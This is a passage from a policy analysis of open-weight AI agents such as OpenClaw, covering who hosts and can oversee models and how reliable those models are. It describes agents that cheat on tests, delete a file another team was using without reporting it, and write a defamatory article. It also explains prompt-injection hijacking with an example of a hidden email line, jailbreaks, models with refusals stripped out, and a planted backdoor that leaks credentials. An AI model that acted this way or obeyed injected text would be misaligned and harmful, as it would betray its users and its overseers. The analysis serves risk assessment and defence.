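Premise 2 is that people whom closed providers won't serve end up using open-weight models, which are weaker. The best place to check this is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many hobbyists run on their own computers, often with a lot of access and little supervision.

### What OpenClaw can reach

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It is a harness with no model of its own. Users message it through WhatsApp or Telegram, and it manages their files and email, browses the web and runs commands on their machine. Fortune (2026) describes it as "always on" because it acts without waiting for a prompt.

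*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts from late January to late April 2026 in which people described using OpenClaw themselves. Users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number for it and a debit card "with access to capital". Another wanted their Mac to stop asking permission for things they had already told the agent to do. Among posts that described a consequence of using the agent, 6,955 were mainly about its cost and 1,026 were mainly about risks to data or systems. These users seem to have thought far more about cost than about danger, though a language model sorted the posts and people who post on Reddit may not be typical.

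Many also left their agents open to strangers. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying autonomous agents, cites reports that more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and that known attacks would work directly on over 15,000 of them. About a week later, The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gave an estimate of just over 135,000 running copies, which is hard to reconcile with the 500,000 figure.

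Users choose a model by naming it in OpenClaw's configuration file, so switching takes one edit. The agent keeps its access to the user's files and accounts after a switch because OpenClaw holds the permissions. Many users go through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies under a single account. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains that the service can also pick a model for each request. According to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, people had run OpenClaw on 498 different models by late November 2026.

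### OpenRouter's ranking

OpenRouter ranks models by how many tokens OpenClaw users process with them over 30 days. The totals below are the summed token counts of the top 20 models in its May and November rankings.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All top-20 models | 7.8 trillion tokens | 11.9 trillion tokens |
| Anthropic's Claude models | 23% | 2% |
| Closed models from Google and OpenAI | 12% | 2% |
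| Most-used model | GLM 5 Turbo (11%) | Step 5 Preview (52%) |

Closed models' share of the tokens fell from at least 35% in May to about 4% in November. The May share was about half if GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen3.6 Plus, which OpenRouter doesn't describe as open, were closed too. Five of the 20 models in November were closed, and the other 15 all appear to be open-weight, including the leader, Step 5 Preview. Its developer, the Chinese company StepFun, released the weights on 15 October, according to IT之家's *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 大模型权重开放，支持 100 万 token 上下文窗口*.

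Most of this use was not on the strongest open models either. Kimi K3 had 0.6% of the November tokens and GLM-5.3 had 2%. Step 5 Preview scored 29 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its successor scored 40, according to StepFun figures in *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026). The lag of three to ten months applies to the best open model available, so these users were probably further behind.

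A single launch can distort these rankings. In August, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter under a false name, and users of all kinds ran about 23 trillion tokens through it in six days, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). That is nearly twice what OpenClaw's top 20 models processed in November's 30-day window. Step 5 Preview's 52% share may be as short-lived. Without that model, closed models' share of the November tokens would be 8%.

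### The users OpenRouter doesn't see

A bigger problem is that OpenRouter carries only a small share of all AI traffic, and customers of closed models often buy directly from the developer. On 5 March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only fifth in the OpenClaw ranking, behind Step 3.5 Flash, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】階躍星辰Step 3.5 Flash全面開源，衝上OpenClaw榜首* (2026). A month later, The Decoder judged in *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) that Anthropic probably handled most OpenClaw traffic. Both could be true, because people using a Claude subscription had no reason to go through OpenRouter.

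Suppose OpenRouter carries a share s of all OpenClaw use, and closed models have a share c of the rest. With November's 4%, the overall closed share is

closed share = 0.04s + c(1 − s)

If half of OpenClaw use goes through OpenRouter and 60% of the rest runs on closed models, closed models account for 32% of all OpenClaw use. If only a tenth goes through OpenRouter and the 60% stays the same, they account for 54%. Nobody has published OpenRouter's share of OpenClaw use or the closed-model share of the rest, so the ranking doesn't show which kind of model most OpenClaw users run.

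Other data only partly fill the gap. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found substantial use of open-weight models and a rise in agentic use across 100 trillion tokens, but those tokens also came from OpenRouter. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed a representative panel of American adults in three waves in March and April 2026. In the last wave, 4.3% had used Claude in the past week. That figure represents millions of people but doesn't show how many were running agents. Ma and colleagues found that people discussed the underlying model more than any other part of OpenClaw, but they didn't count which models people named. Researchers also can't identify the models from what the agents produce because, as Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* notes, OpenClaw acts under its user's own identity and leaves nothing public that outsiders can trace to it.

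Token counts for other agents are no more reliable than OpenClaw's. Codesota's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026) reports 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in August for Hermes Agent, a rival, and 0.14 trillion for OpenClaw. The OpenClaw number is less than a fiftieth of its May figure, so the August count was probably incomplete.

People who run models on their own hardware are missing from OpenRouter's data too, and they use much weaker models. *Silent Brothers* reports on a 293-day scan by the security research group SentinelLABS and the company Censys for computers running Ollama, a program for hosting models at home or on a rented server. They found 175,108 that anyone on the internet could reach. The most common models were from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

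This is the closest thing to data on careless users in particular. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so somebody had to change a setting to expose each of these computers. Almost half reported tool-calling support, which would let their models act as agents if the owners had connected any tools. So careless users seem to run weak models, at least among people who self-host.

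### What happened when Claude got expensive

Anthropic's billing change for subscribers who used outside harnesses on the flat-rate Claude Pro and Max plans took effect in early April 2026, starting with OpenClaw. Anthropic cited cost and capacity, not safety, as its reasons. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web reports that an OpenClaw agent working for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of Claude at API prices, while a Max subscription cost $200 a month.

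Subscribers could still pay for what they used, though some reported bills 10 to 50 times higher. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open source. The Decoder reports that Cherny himself contributed improvements to OpenClaw that should make it cheaper to run on the API. The episode therefore shows how users respond to a price rise, and a ban would presumably affect them more.

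Hugging Face's guide *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), published about a week before the change took effect, offers two ways to move an agent to open models. For users who want a capable agent again as quickly as possible, it recommends GLM-5 on a hosting company's servers. For those who want privacy and no API bill, it recommends running a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Users could also ask Claude Code to make the switch. Hugging Face sells access to hosted open models, so it stood to gain from the move.

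It is unknown how many people followed this advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fifth place in OpenRouter's rankings in March to third in May, which suggests that some subscribers first stayed with Claude and paid by the token. By November, Claude tokens in the top 20 had fallen by 87%, while the top-20 total had risen by 52%. Other models seem to have displaced Claude as OpenClaw use grew. But most of the fall came well after April, and newer open models had come out by then, so Anthropic's rule can't fully explain it.

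The Reddit posts, which run until three weeks after the change, also suggest that people seldom stopped delegating to agents. When an agent failed, users changed the model or the host, or gave it less ambitious tasks. Those who worried about cost looked for a cheaper arrangement. One reported getting more use of Claude from a $40 GitHub Copilot plan than from $100 of Claude team accounts. Premise 2 leaves out this kind of displacement, in which users switch to a cheaper way of buying the same closed models.

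People who did move to a hosted open model may not have given up much capability. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding tasks inside OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 77.1% of the tasks, GLM-5.1 72.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 71.7%. The gap is probably larger on long jobs, where open models tend to fall further behind.

### Why people choose open or closed models

Price is an obvious reason to choose an open model, but it doesn't explain every choice. In November, a million tokens of output from GLM-5.3 cost $1.40 on OpenRouter, compared with $10 for Claude Opus 5.5 even at a discounted batch rate, and two of Nvidia's open models were free. Yet Step 5 Preview was by far the most popular model at a listed $2.70 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna cost $0.50. Some users may have had unlisted discounts. Since closed models can also be cheap, people who chose an open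 model to save money could easily switch back.

Some users want privacy. One of the Reddit posters kept local models "for internal stuff only". Tech Policy Press notes that OpenClaw users can run a small open-weight model for sensitive tasks so that no data leaves the device. They can also rotate between providers so that no single company has a full record of what they do.

Few computers in the scan data showed signs of running models without refusals, a much-debated feature of open models. SentinelLABS found at least 201, or about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is higher, because the scan caught only instructions visible from outside, and people can also download models with the refusals already removed.

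Closed models appeal mainly because they are reliable. One user warned that free models "don't always fail loudly" and may return unfinished work without saying so. Small local models do worse still. In February, the hobbyist rlerdorf used OpenClaw to ask a range of models four easy questions, such as whether any local shop had flank steak on sale and when the next rocket launch was (*OpenClaw Model Research*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, running on the hobbyist's own machine, searched the web instead of using the tools installed for the job, and a small GLM model chose the wrong tools and made up answers. A larger Qwen model didn't fit on the graphics card once OpenClaw added its instructions of about 19,000 tokens. rlerdorf concluded that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are inadequate for OpenClaw. The test was small, but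 its failures give an ambitious user a practical reason to stay with a large hosted model.

### Tokens and recklessness

A model can use a lot of tokens without doing much. In the same test, the small model Devstral Small started 41 helper agents and used 357,000 tokens on the question about steak, but gave no answer. An agent left running also uses tokens while idle. One Reddit user found that their agent was calling Claude Sonnet 48 times a day to check for new tasks.

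People may also use different models for the riskiest jobs than for routine ones. After the test, rlerdorf set OpenClaw to send light and medium tasks to xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap closed model, and complex ones to Claude Sonnet. If many people divide their work like this, cheap models will process most of the tokens, while frontier models do the jobs where mistakes matter most.

One well-known case of reckless use doesn't fit premise 2 well. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun wrote a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, after the project rejected its code. The Decoder reports that the agent's anonymous operator called it a "social experiment". He had given the agent its own accounts and told it to find software projects and work on them independently. He also rotated between models from several providers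 so that no company could see everything the agent was doing, which meant he didn't need to restrict himself to open-weight models to avoid oversight.

Even if the ranking covered every user, it would give only the share of all use on each kind of model, and premise 2 is about reckless use:

reckless runs on closed models ÷ reckless runs on open models = (closed share × closed recklessness rate) ÷ (open share × open recklessness rate)

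If tokens are a rough proxy for runs, closed models accounted for about 4% of runs in November and 35% in May. For closed models to account for half of all reckless runs, a run on a closed model would have to be 24 times as likely to be reckless as one on an open-weight model at November's share, but slightly less than twice as likely at May's. A factor of two is easy to imagine, since people might well trust a stronger model with more, but a factor of 24 is not.

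Measuring the recklessness rates would require records that link the model in each run to the access it had, whether a person had to approve its actions, how long it ran unattended and what went wrong. OpenClaw's developers could collect these from users who agree to share them. Security researchers who scan for exposed agents could record which model each one uses, as SentinelLABS did for Ollama. The easiest first step would be to reread the 73,093 Reddit posts and note which model each person was using when they gave their agent a debit card or turned off its permission requests.

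## Can the companies that host open-weight models control their use?

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with open-weight models, whose users can avoid such oversight by self-hosting. But many users run these models through an inference host instead, and the host's servers process everything these users send and receive, as Anthropic's do.

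Users therefore fall into three groups: customers of closed providers, customers of inference hosts, and people who self-host. Self-hosting has two rows in the table below because some self-hosters rent their machines.

| Who runs the model | Who can read and block requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of a closed model | The developer | The developer |
| An inference host | The host | The host, though others may offer the same model |
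| The user, on a rented server | Normally nobody | The cloud company, by shutting down the server |
| The user, on their own machine | Nobody | Nobody |

### Why the largest open models need a host

The memory that a model's weights take up is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Before the release, the cloud company Northflank calculated that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The released files total about 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot kept some parameters at higher precision.

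Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights would fill 49 of them. Epoch AI gives a 2025 price of just under $2,500 per card, so the cards alone would cost about $120,000. Compressing the weights to 2 bits per parameter would cut the number of cards to 22, but would probably make the model perform somewhat worse.

K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor. At 4 bits each, those take up 52 gigabytes, and the selection changes from token to token, so the computer needs quick access to all of the model's parameters. A hobbyist could keep the weights on a disk and load them as needed, but if the disk reads 10 gigabytes a second, each token takes about five seconds. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, describes a coding session in which K3 produced 82,307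 tokens. Dubach used K3 through OpenRouter and paid $7.18. Producing the same output from the disk would have taken about five days.

A company could rent a server to run K3. AMD says the model fits on one with eight of its MI355X chips, although Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for regular service. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, whether or not anyone used them. Dubach's whole session cost as much as renting the eight chips for 11 minutes.

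Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, says the practical way to use K3 is through a hosted service, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For self-hosting, it suggests the smaller Kimi K2.6 or K2.7, on hardware that starts at $1.09 an hour. That is probably the price of one older chip, in which case a server with eight would cost about $9 an hour.

Analysts quoted in VOA's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) also expect most companies to struggle to run K3 themselves. In August, Moonshot was reportedly in early talks to offer the model through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. If the talks succeed, more of K3's use will pass through large American companies that could monitor it.

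### How far behind is a home graphics card?

People who insist on using their own hardware have to settle for smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, which came out 222 days earlier. xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model released six days before EXAONE, scored 87%.

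Epoch AI had not published an update by late November 2026. Wccftech's *AI Has Taken Over the Consumer GPU Market* (2026) reported in February that neither Nvidia nor AMD planned to launch a new consumer card that year, so the hardware has probably changed little. But both small models and frontier models have improved, so the lag could have grown or shrunk.

Epoch AI also warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. For open models in general, the lag on private benchmarks was about 1.8 times the lag on public ones. If the same ratio holds for small models, their lag would be about 11 to 22 months rather than 6 to 12.

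The premise of a lag of "a year or more" probably still holds for people limited to one home graphics card, at least on unfamiliar work. It is especially plausible for agents, given how badly small local models did in rlerdorf's OpenClaw test.

Phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz calculates that a phone could run a model as good as GPT-4o about 23 months after GPT-4o's release. He thinks laptops catch up with the frontier in three to four months. However, his measure for GPT-4o is a test of short programming problems, which is a poor guide to how an agent performs on long tasks.

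OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the range of 11 to 22 months is right, models that run on home graphics cards will match its hacking ability between August 2027 and July 2028, some months after the largest open models do. The extra time helps only against people who can't or won't use someone else's computer, because everyone else can use the larger model through a host.

### What a host could do

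A host has most of the powers of a closed provider. It can check customers' identities before opening accounts, keep records of requests, limit usage, filter prompts and outputs, and suspend customers. It can do all of this without having trained the model. A classifier that screens a model's output can work on GLM-5.2, which refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's test, as well as on Claude. Hosts could restore, on their own servers, much of the control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

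Some of these powers work better against careless use than refusals do, because they don't depend on a request looking dangerous. OpenRouter's record of Dubach's session covered 115 requests and included token counts and costs. A host can use records like these to notice an agent that never stops, without reading its output.

A host could also pause every new account after $50 of spending until the customer confirmed they wanted to continue. Dubach's requests cost about six cents each, so an agent making similar ones would get through about 800 before its owner had to respond. The pause would stop an agent its owner had forgotten, but it would do little about an owner who raised the limit without checking on the agent. An agent could also delete a database in far fewer than 800 requests.

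Hosts compete partly on how little customer data they keep. Akamai, a cloud company that hosts Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, promises not to retain prompts or answers. Its audit logs of calls to the models are in limited availability. Customers can also reserve a chip and run their own modified models on it, which could presumably include a model with its refusals removed.

A host that promises zero retention can still filter requests, because a classifier can check each one as it passes through. But the host can't review past transcripts, even if a victim contacts it. Anthropic found the three breaches by its own agents months later, by searching transcripts it had saved.

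Microsoft describes a more active approach. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the head of its AI red team, told Reuters that the company evaluates models before release for risks that include tool use, and monitors for new threats and patterns of misuse (Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn*, 2026). But he was talking about adversaries, and a system built to detect them may not flag a well-meaning customer whose agent has too much access.

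### Moving to another host

Someone banned by one host of an open-weight model can get the same model elsewhere, whereas someone banned by Anthropic loses Claude, at least under that account. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. It adds that competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. That presumably leaves little money for monitoring.

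Suppose that n hosts offer a model and each turns away a reckless customer with probability r, independently of the others. Then

chance of finding a willing host = 1 − rⁿ

If ten hosts each independently turn away 90% of such customers, a customer who tries all ten still has a 65% chance of being served by at least one. A real customer might do better by seeking out the least strict host, so strict rules at nine of the ten may achieve very little.

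Switching models takes little effort. Dubach kept the Claude Code harness and changed only the model behind it, and was soon forgetting that it wasn't Claude. Switching hosts is easier still, because the model stays the same. Akamai's service accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so software written for another service that uses this format usually needs only a new address and key. A router can switch hosts automatically when one fails or refuses a request. The host may then know only the router as its customer, and not whose agent it is serving.

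Developers can't necessarily impose rules on hosts either. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*, the licence requires no registration and sets no limits on use. A host in a country with no rules on AI can offer the model worldwide on whatever terms it likes.

### Rented servers and home computers

A cloud company that rents out a bare server sees less than an inference host does. It knows who is paying and how hard the chips are working, but it normally doesn't see the prompts or even which model is running. It can still shut the server down if a victim reports an attack, but this stops an agent only after it has caused trouble, and only if the victim can trace the attack and the agent hasn't moved elsewhere.

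On a home computer, only the user can add safeguards. Microsoft and Nvidia warn businesses about the same problem in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise organisations that run open-weight models to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle, starting with a check that the files are the ones the developer published. Reckless users are the least likely to take such advice. The security company ProjectDiscovery showed the danger of skipping that check by using a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. The altered model output a project's credentials when a trigger appeared in its input.

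Strangers can also gain access to self-hosted models. In the SentinelLABS and Censys scan of exposed home and rented machines, the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. They also warned that criminals could take over exposed machines and use the models without an account or a graphics card of their own. About 30% of the machines were in China and 20% in the United States, so no single government could deal with most of them.

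### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules require companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. OpenAI introduced a voluntary version for its own models in April 2025. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025) reports that organisations had to supply a government-issued ID, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called it a "baby step", because criminals can hijack accounts that have already been verified.

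In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed something similar for cloud companies. Its draft rule would require American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*).

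Even if the department adopted this draft, it would miss many relevant users. It doesn't cover American customers. It also applies only to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). That definition clearly includes rented servers but arguably excludes inference hosts that offer a fixed menu of models, which are the easiest way to use a large model.

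A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further in some respects, but it has a different purpose. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls wrote that the rule is meant to stop restricted countries from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. They must also keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also covers sales through intermediaries, so operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud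 Computing*, 2026). Some data centres already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That suits a rule aimed at training and large commercial services. An eight-chip server that can run K3 reaches only a few percent of the threshold, even though its chips are newer and faster than the H100. A hobbyist in Ohio or Berlin could rent one without the rule applying.

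The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, to cover it. The House had passed that bill, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* noted that it still needed approval from the Senate and the president. If the rule stays in force, the government will at least have a working system for making data centres ask about their customers, and it could later lower the threshold or change the questions.

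### The privacy objection

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues against broad know-your-customer duties for AI. A security firm that had to describe its work to a provider might reveal its clients' unpatched flaws. Such a requirement would create records from thousands of firms that together would show attackers where the weak points were. Researchers and journalists who knew a provider was logging their questions for possible government review might stop asking them, or move to foreign and open-weight tools.

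The Cato Institute also doubts that the checks would catch many criminals. It compares them with American bank reporting, which in one year cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That is about one investigation per 100,000 reports, but the ratio understates the reports' usefulness because other agencies use them too. People try to avoid bank reports by splitting their deposits into smaller sums. An AI user could similarly avoid the checks by spreading work across accounts and providers, or by running an open-weight model at home.

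The argument about evasion is weaker for reckless users than for criminals. The Cato Institute expects honest customers to answer truthfully and bad actors to lie, and most careless people are honest. Someone who has given an agent a debit card and no spending limit might well admit it if a host asked. But know-your-customer rules usually cover the customer's identity, which doesn't show how closely anyone watches the agent. A host would learn more by asking what the agent can access and who can stop it. It could ask this without keeping any prompts, avoiding much of the privacy problem.

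Some people would leave a host rather than answer its questions. If nearly all hosts asked, those people would have to run models themselves, and the ones with only a home graphics card would probably move from models three to ten months behind the frontier to models a year or more behind. Checks by hosts could therefore lengthen the effective lag even for users who evade them. The checks would not stop someone willing to spend $40 an hour on a server, unless the cloud company asked the same questions.

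## Are weaker open-weight agents safer or more dangerous to delegate to?

The damage a reckless user does with a model depends on both its capability and how reliably it behaves, which includes whether it keeps to the job its user meant, whether strangers can take control of it, and whether it declines to do serious harm. The lag argument assumes that reckless users do less damage with weaker models, but capability and reliability can vary separately. Benchmark scores and time horizons measure only capability. An open-weight model that trails the frontier by four months in capability could be level with it in reliability, or much further behind.

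Reckless users depend more than anyone else on the agent behaving well. A company that reviews each action can stop an agent before it deletes the wrong folder, but someone who gave the agent access to their accounts and left it running overnight can't.

### Agents that obey strangers

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the emails and web pages it reads as text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agent will read. This is called prompt injection, or agent hijacking, a term CAISI also uses. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort their inbox, and one email contains a line telling AI assistants to forward all recent invoices to an outside address. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the invoices without stealing a password. The more access the user has given the agent, the more the attacker gains.

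In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests how AI models hold up under attack, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results on 17 benchmarks whose test items it keeps private. The best closed models resisted prompt injection far better than the open ones. iAfrica reports that attackers given 15 attempts hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the Progress Index in early December, was hijacked 64.7% of the time, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

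If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a hijack within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About one in 15 attempts would then succeed against Kimi K3.1 Pro, and one in 650 against Gemini 4 Argon. Older results suggest that the formula is reasonable for a few attempts. In November 2025, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. For 100 attempts it predicts 99%, but the measured figure was only 63%, presumably because the model resists some attacks however often they are repeated.

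Those older results also show that closed models were recently this easy to hijack. Opus 4.5 was the best of its time, but attack rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. The benchmark has since changed, so the two sets of figures don't give an exact lag. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro seems easier to hijack than the best closed model of a year earlier, although it was only 64 days behind in capability at release.

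GLM-5.2 did better in a different test. CAISI built a simulated office and hid attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. It picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. The system needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the American closed models. This part covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

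The tailored attacks are probably closer to the threat a self-hosted agent faces. Anyone can download an open-weight model and refine an attack on their own copy as many times as they like, without a provider noticing. They can then send the attack to everyone whose agent might run on that model.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, such as a set of software tests. The measure only approximates what people want, so models can learn to score well in ways nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this reward hacking. For example, an agent that can't fix a program might edit the test so that the broken program passes.

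Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tasks are ordinary, and some of the failures look just like accidents caused by careless delegation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

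The table combines results from Gray Swan's own page with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
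| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models did worse than most of the closed ones, but the two worst models are closed, so openness alone can't explain the results. Google's scores range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The results more likely depend on how much each developer worked on this behaviour in each model. The Gemini 4 models are among the hardest to hijack but only middling at not cheating, so a developer can evidently fix one problem without fixing the other.

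The comparison includes only four open-weight models, and the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the other intervals are similarly wide, the test can't reliably separate Opus 5 from the best open-weight model.

Gray Swan also has business ties to the companies it ranks. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. OpenAI's models ranked highest for not cheating, but the two lowest-ranked models also belong to clients, and Nvidia, whose Nemotron did worst on hijacking, helps Gray Swan write benchmarks. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and publishes the data, which should make it easier for others to check the ranking.

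Based on these results, a user who switches from an expensive Claude model to an open-weight one to save money will probably get an agent that cheats more. Switching to Gemini 3.8 Flash may be even worse, although a closed provider still controls that model.

### Agents that never refuse

The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos as saying "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". His evidence is the SaferAI test in which GLM-5.2 refused nothing.

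In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 seemed to react to how a request was worded more than to what the work involved. It refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI wrapped them in the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit over as many as 300 turns. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and attacks without objecting.

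This kind of refusal is nearly useless against recklessness, because a careless user doesn't make a malicious request. If their agent ends up attacking somebody's server, it does so through technical steps like those GLM-5.2 carried out in CAISI's test.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran the American models with their providers' classifiers on and GLM-5.2 without any, so the comparison reflects the classifiers as well as the models. The GLM-5.2 result fairly represents what a self-hosting user gets, but not necessarily what an inference host's customer gets.

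Some closed models are also easy to jailbreak. In its July 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit reports running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four closed models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while searches costing more than $14,200 found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

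Cisco found a similar spread when it let attackers keep talking to a model after a refusal. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them. Attacks over long conversations succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2. Cisco later tested 15 closed models, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives success rates from about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Claude models were between 11% and 16%. Turning reasoning on roughly halved Grok's rate, so a single setting can matter more than the choice between some open and closed models.

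Open-weight models differ from closed ones mainly in that users can train out their refusals, often easily, as AISI points out. Users can also download versions whose makers have deliberately removed the guardrails. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, counted thousands of these on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

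Many people who download such a version probably just want a model that doesn't lecture them. But if they use it in an agent, the agent will lack one of the few things that might stop it when they aren't watching.

### Mishap rates and severity

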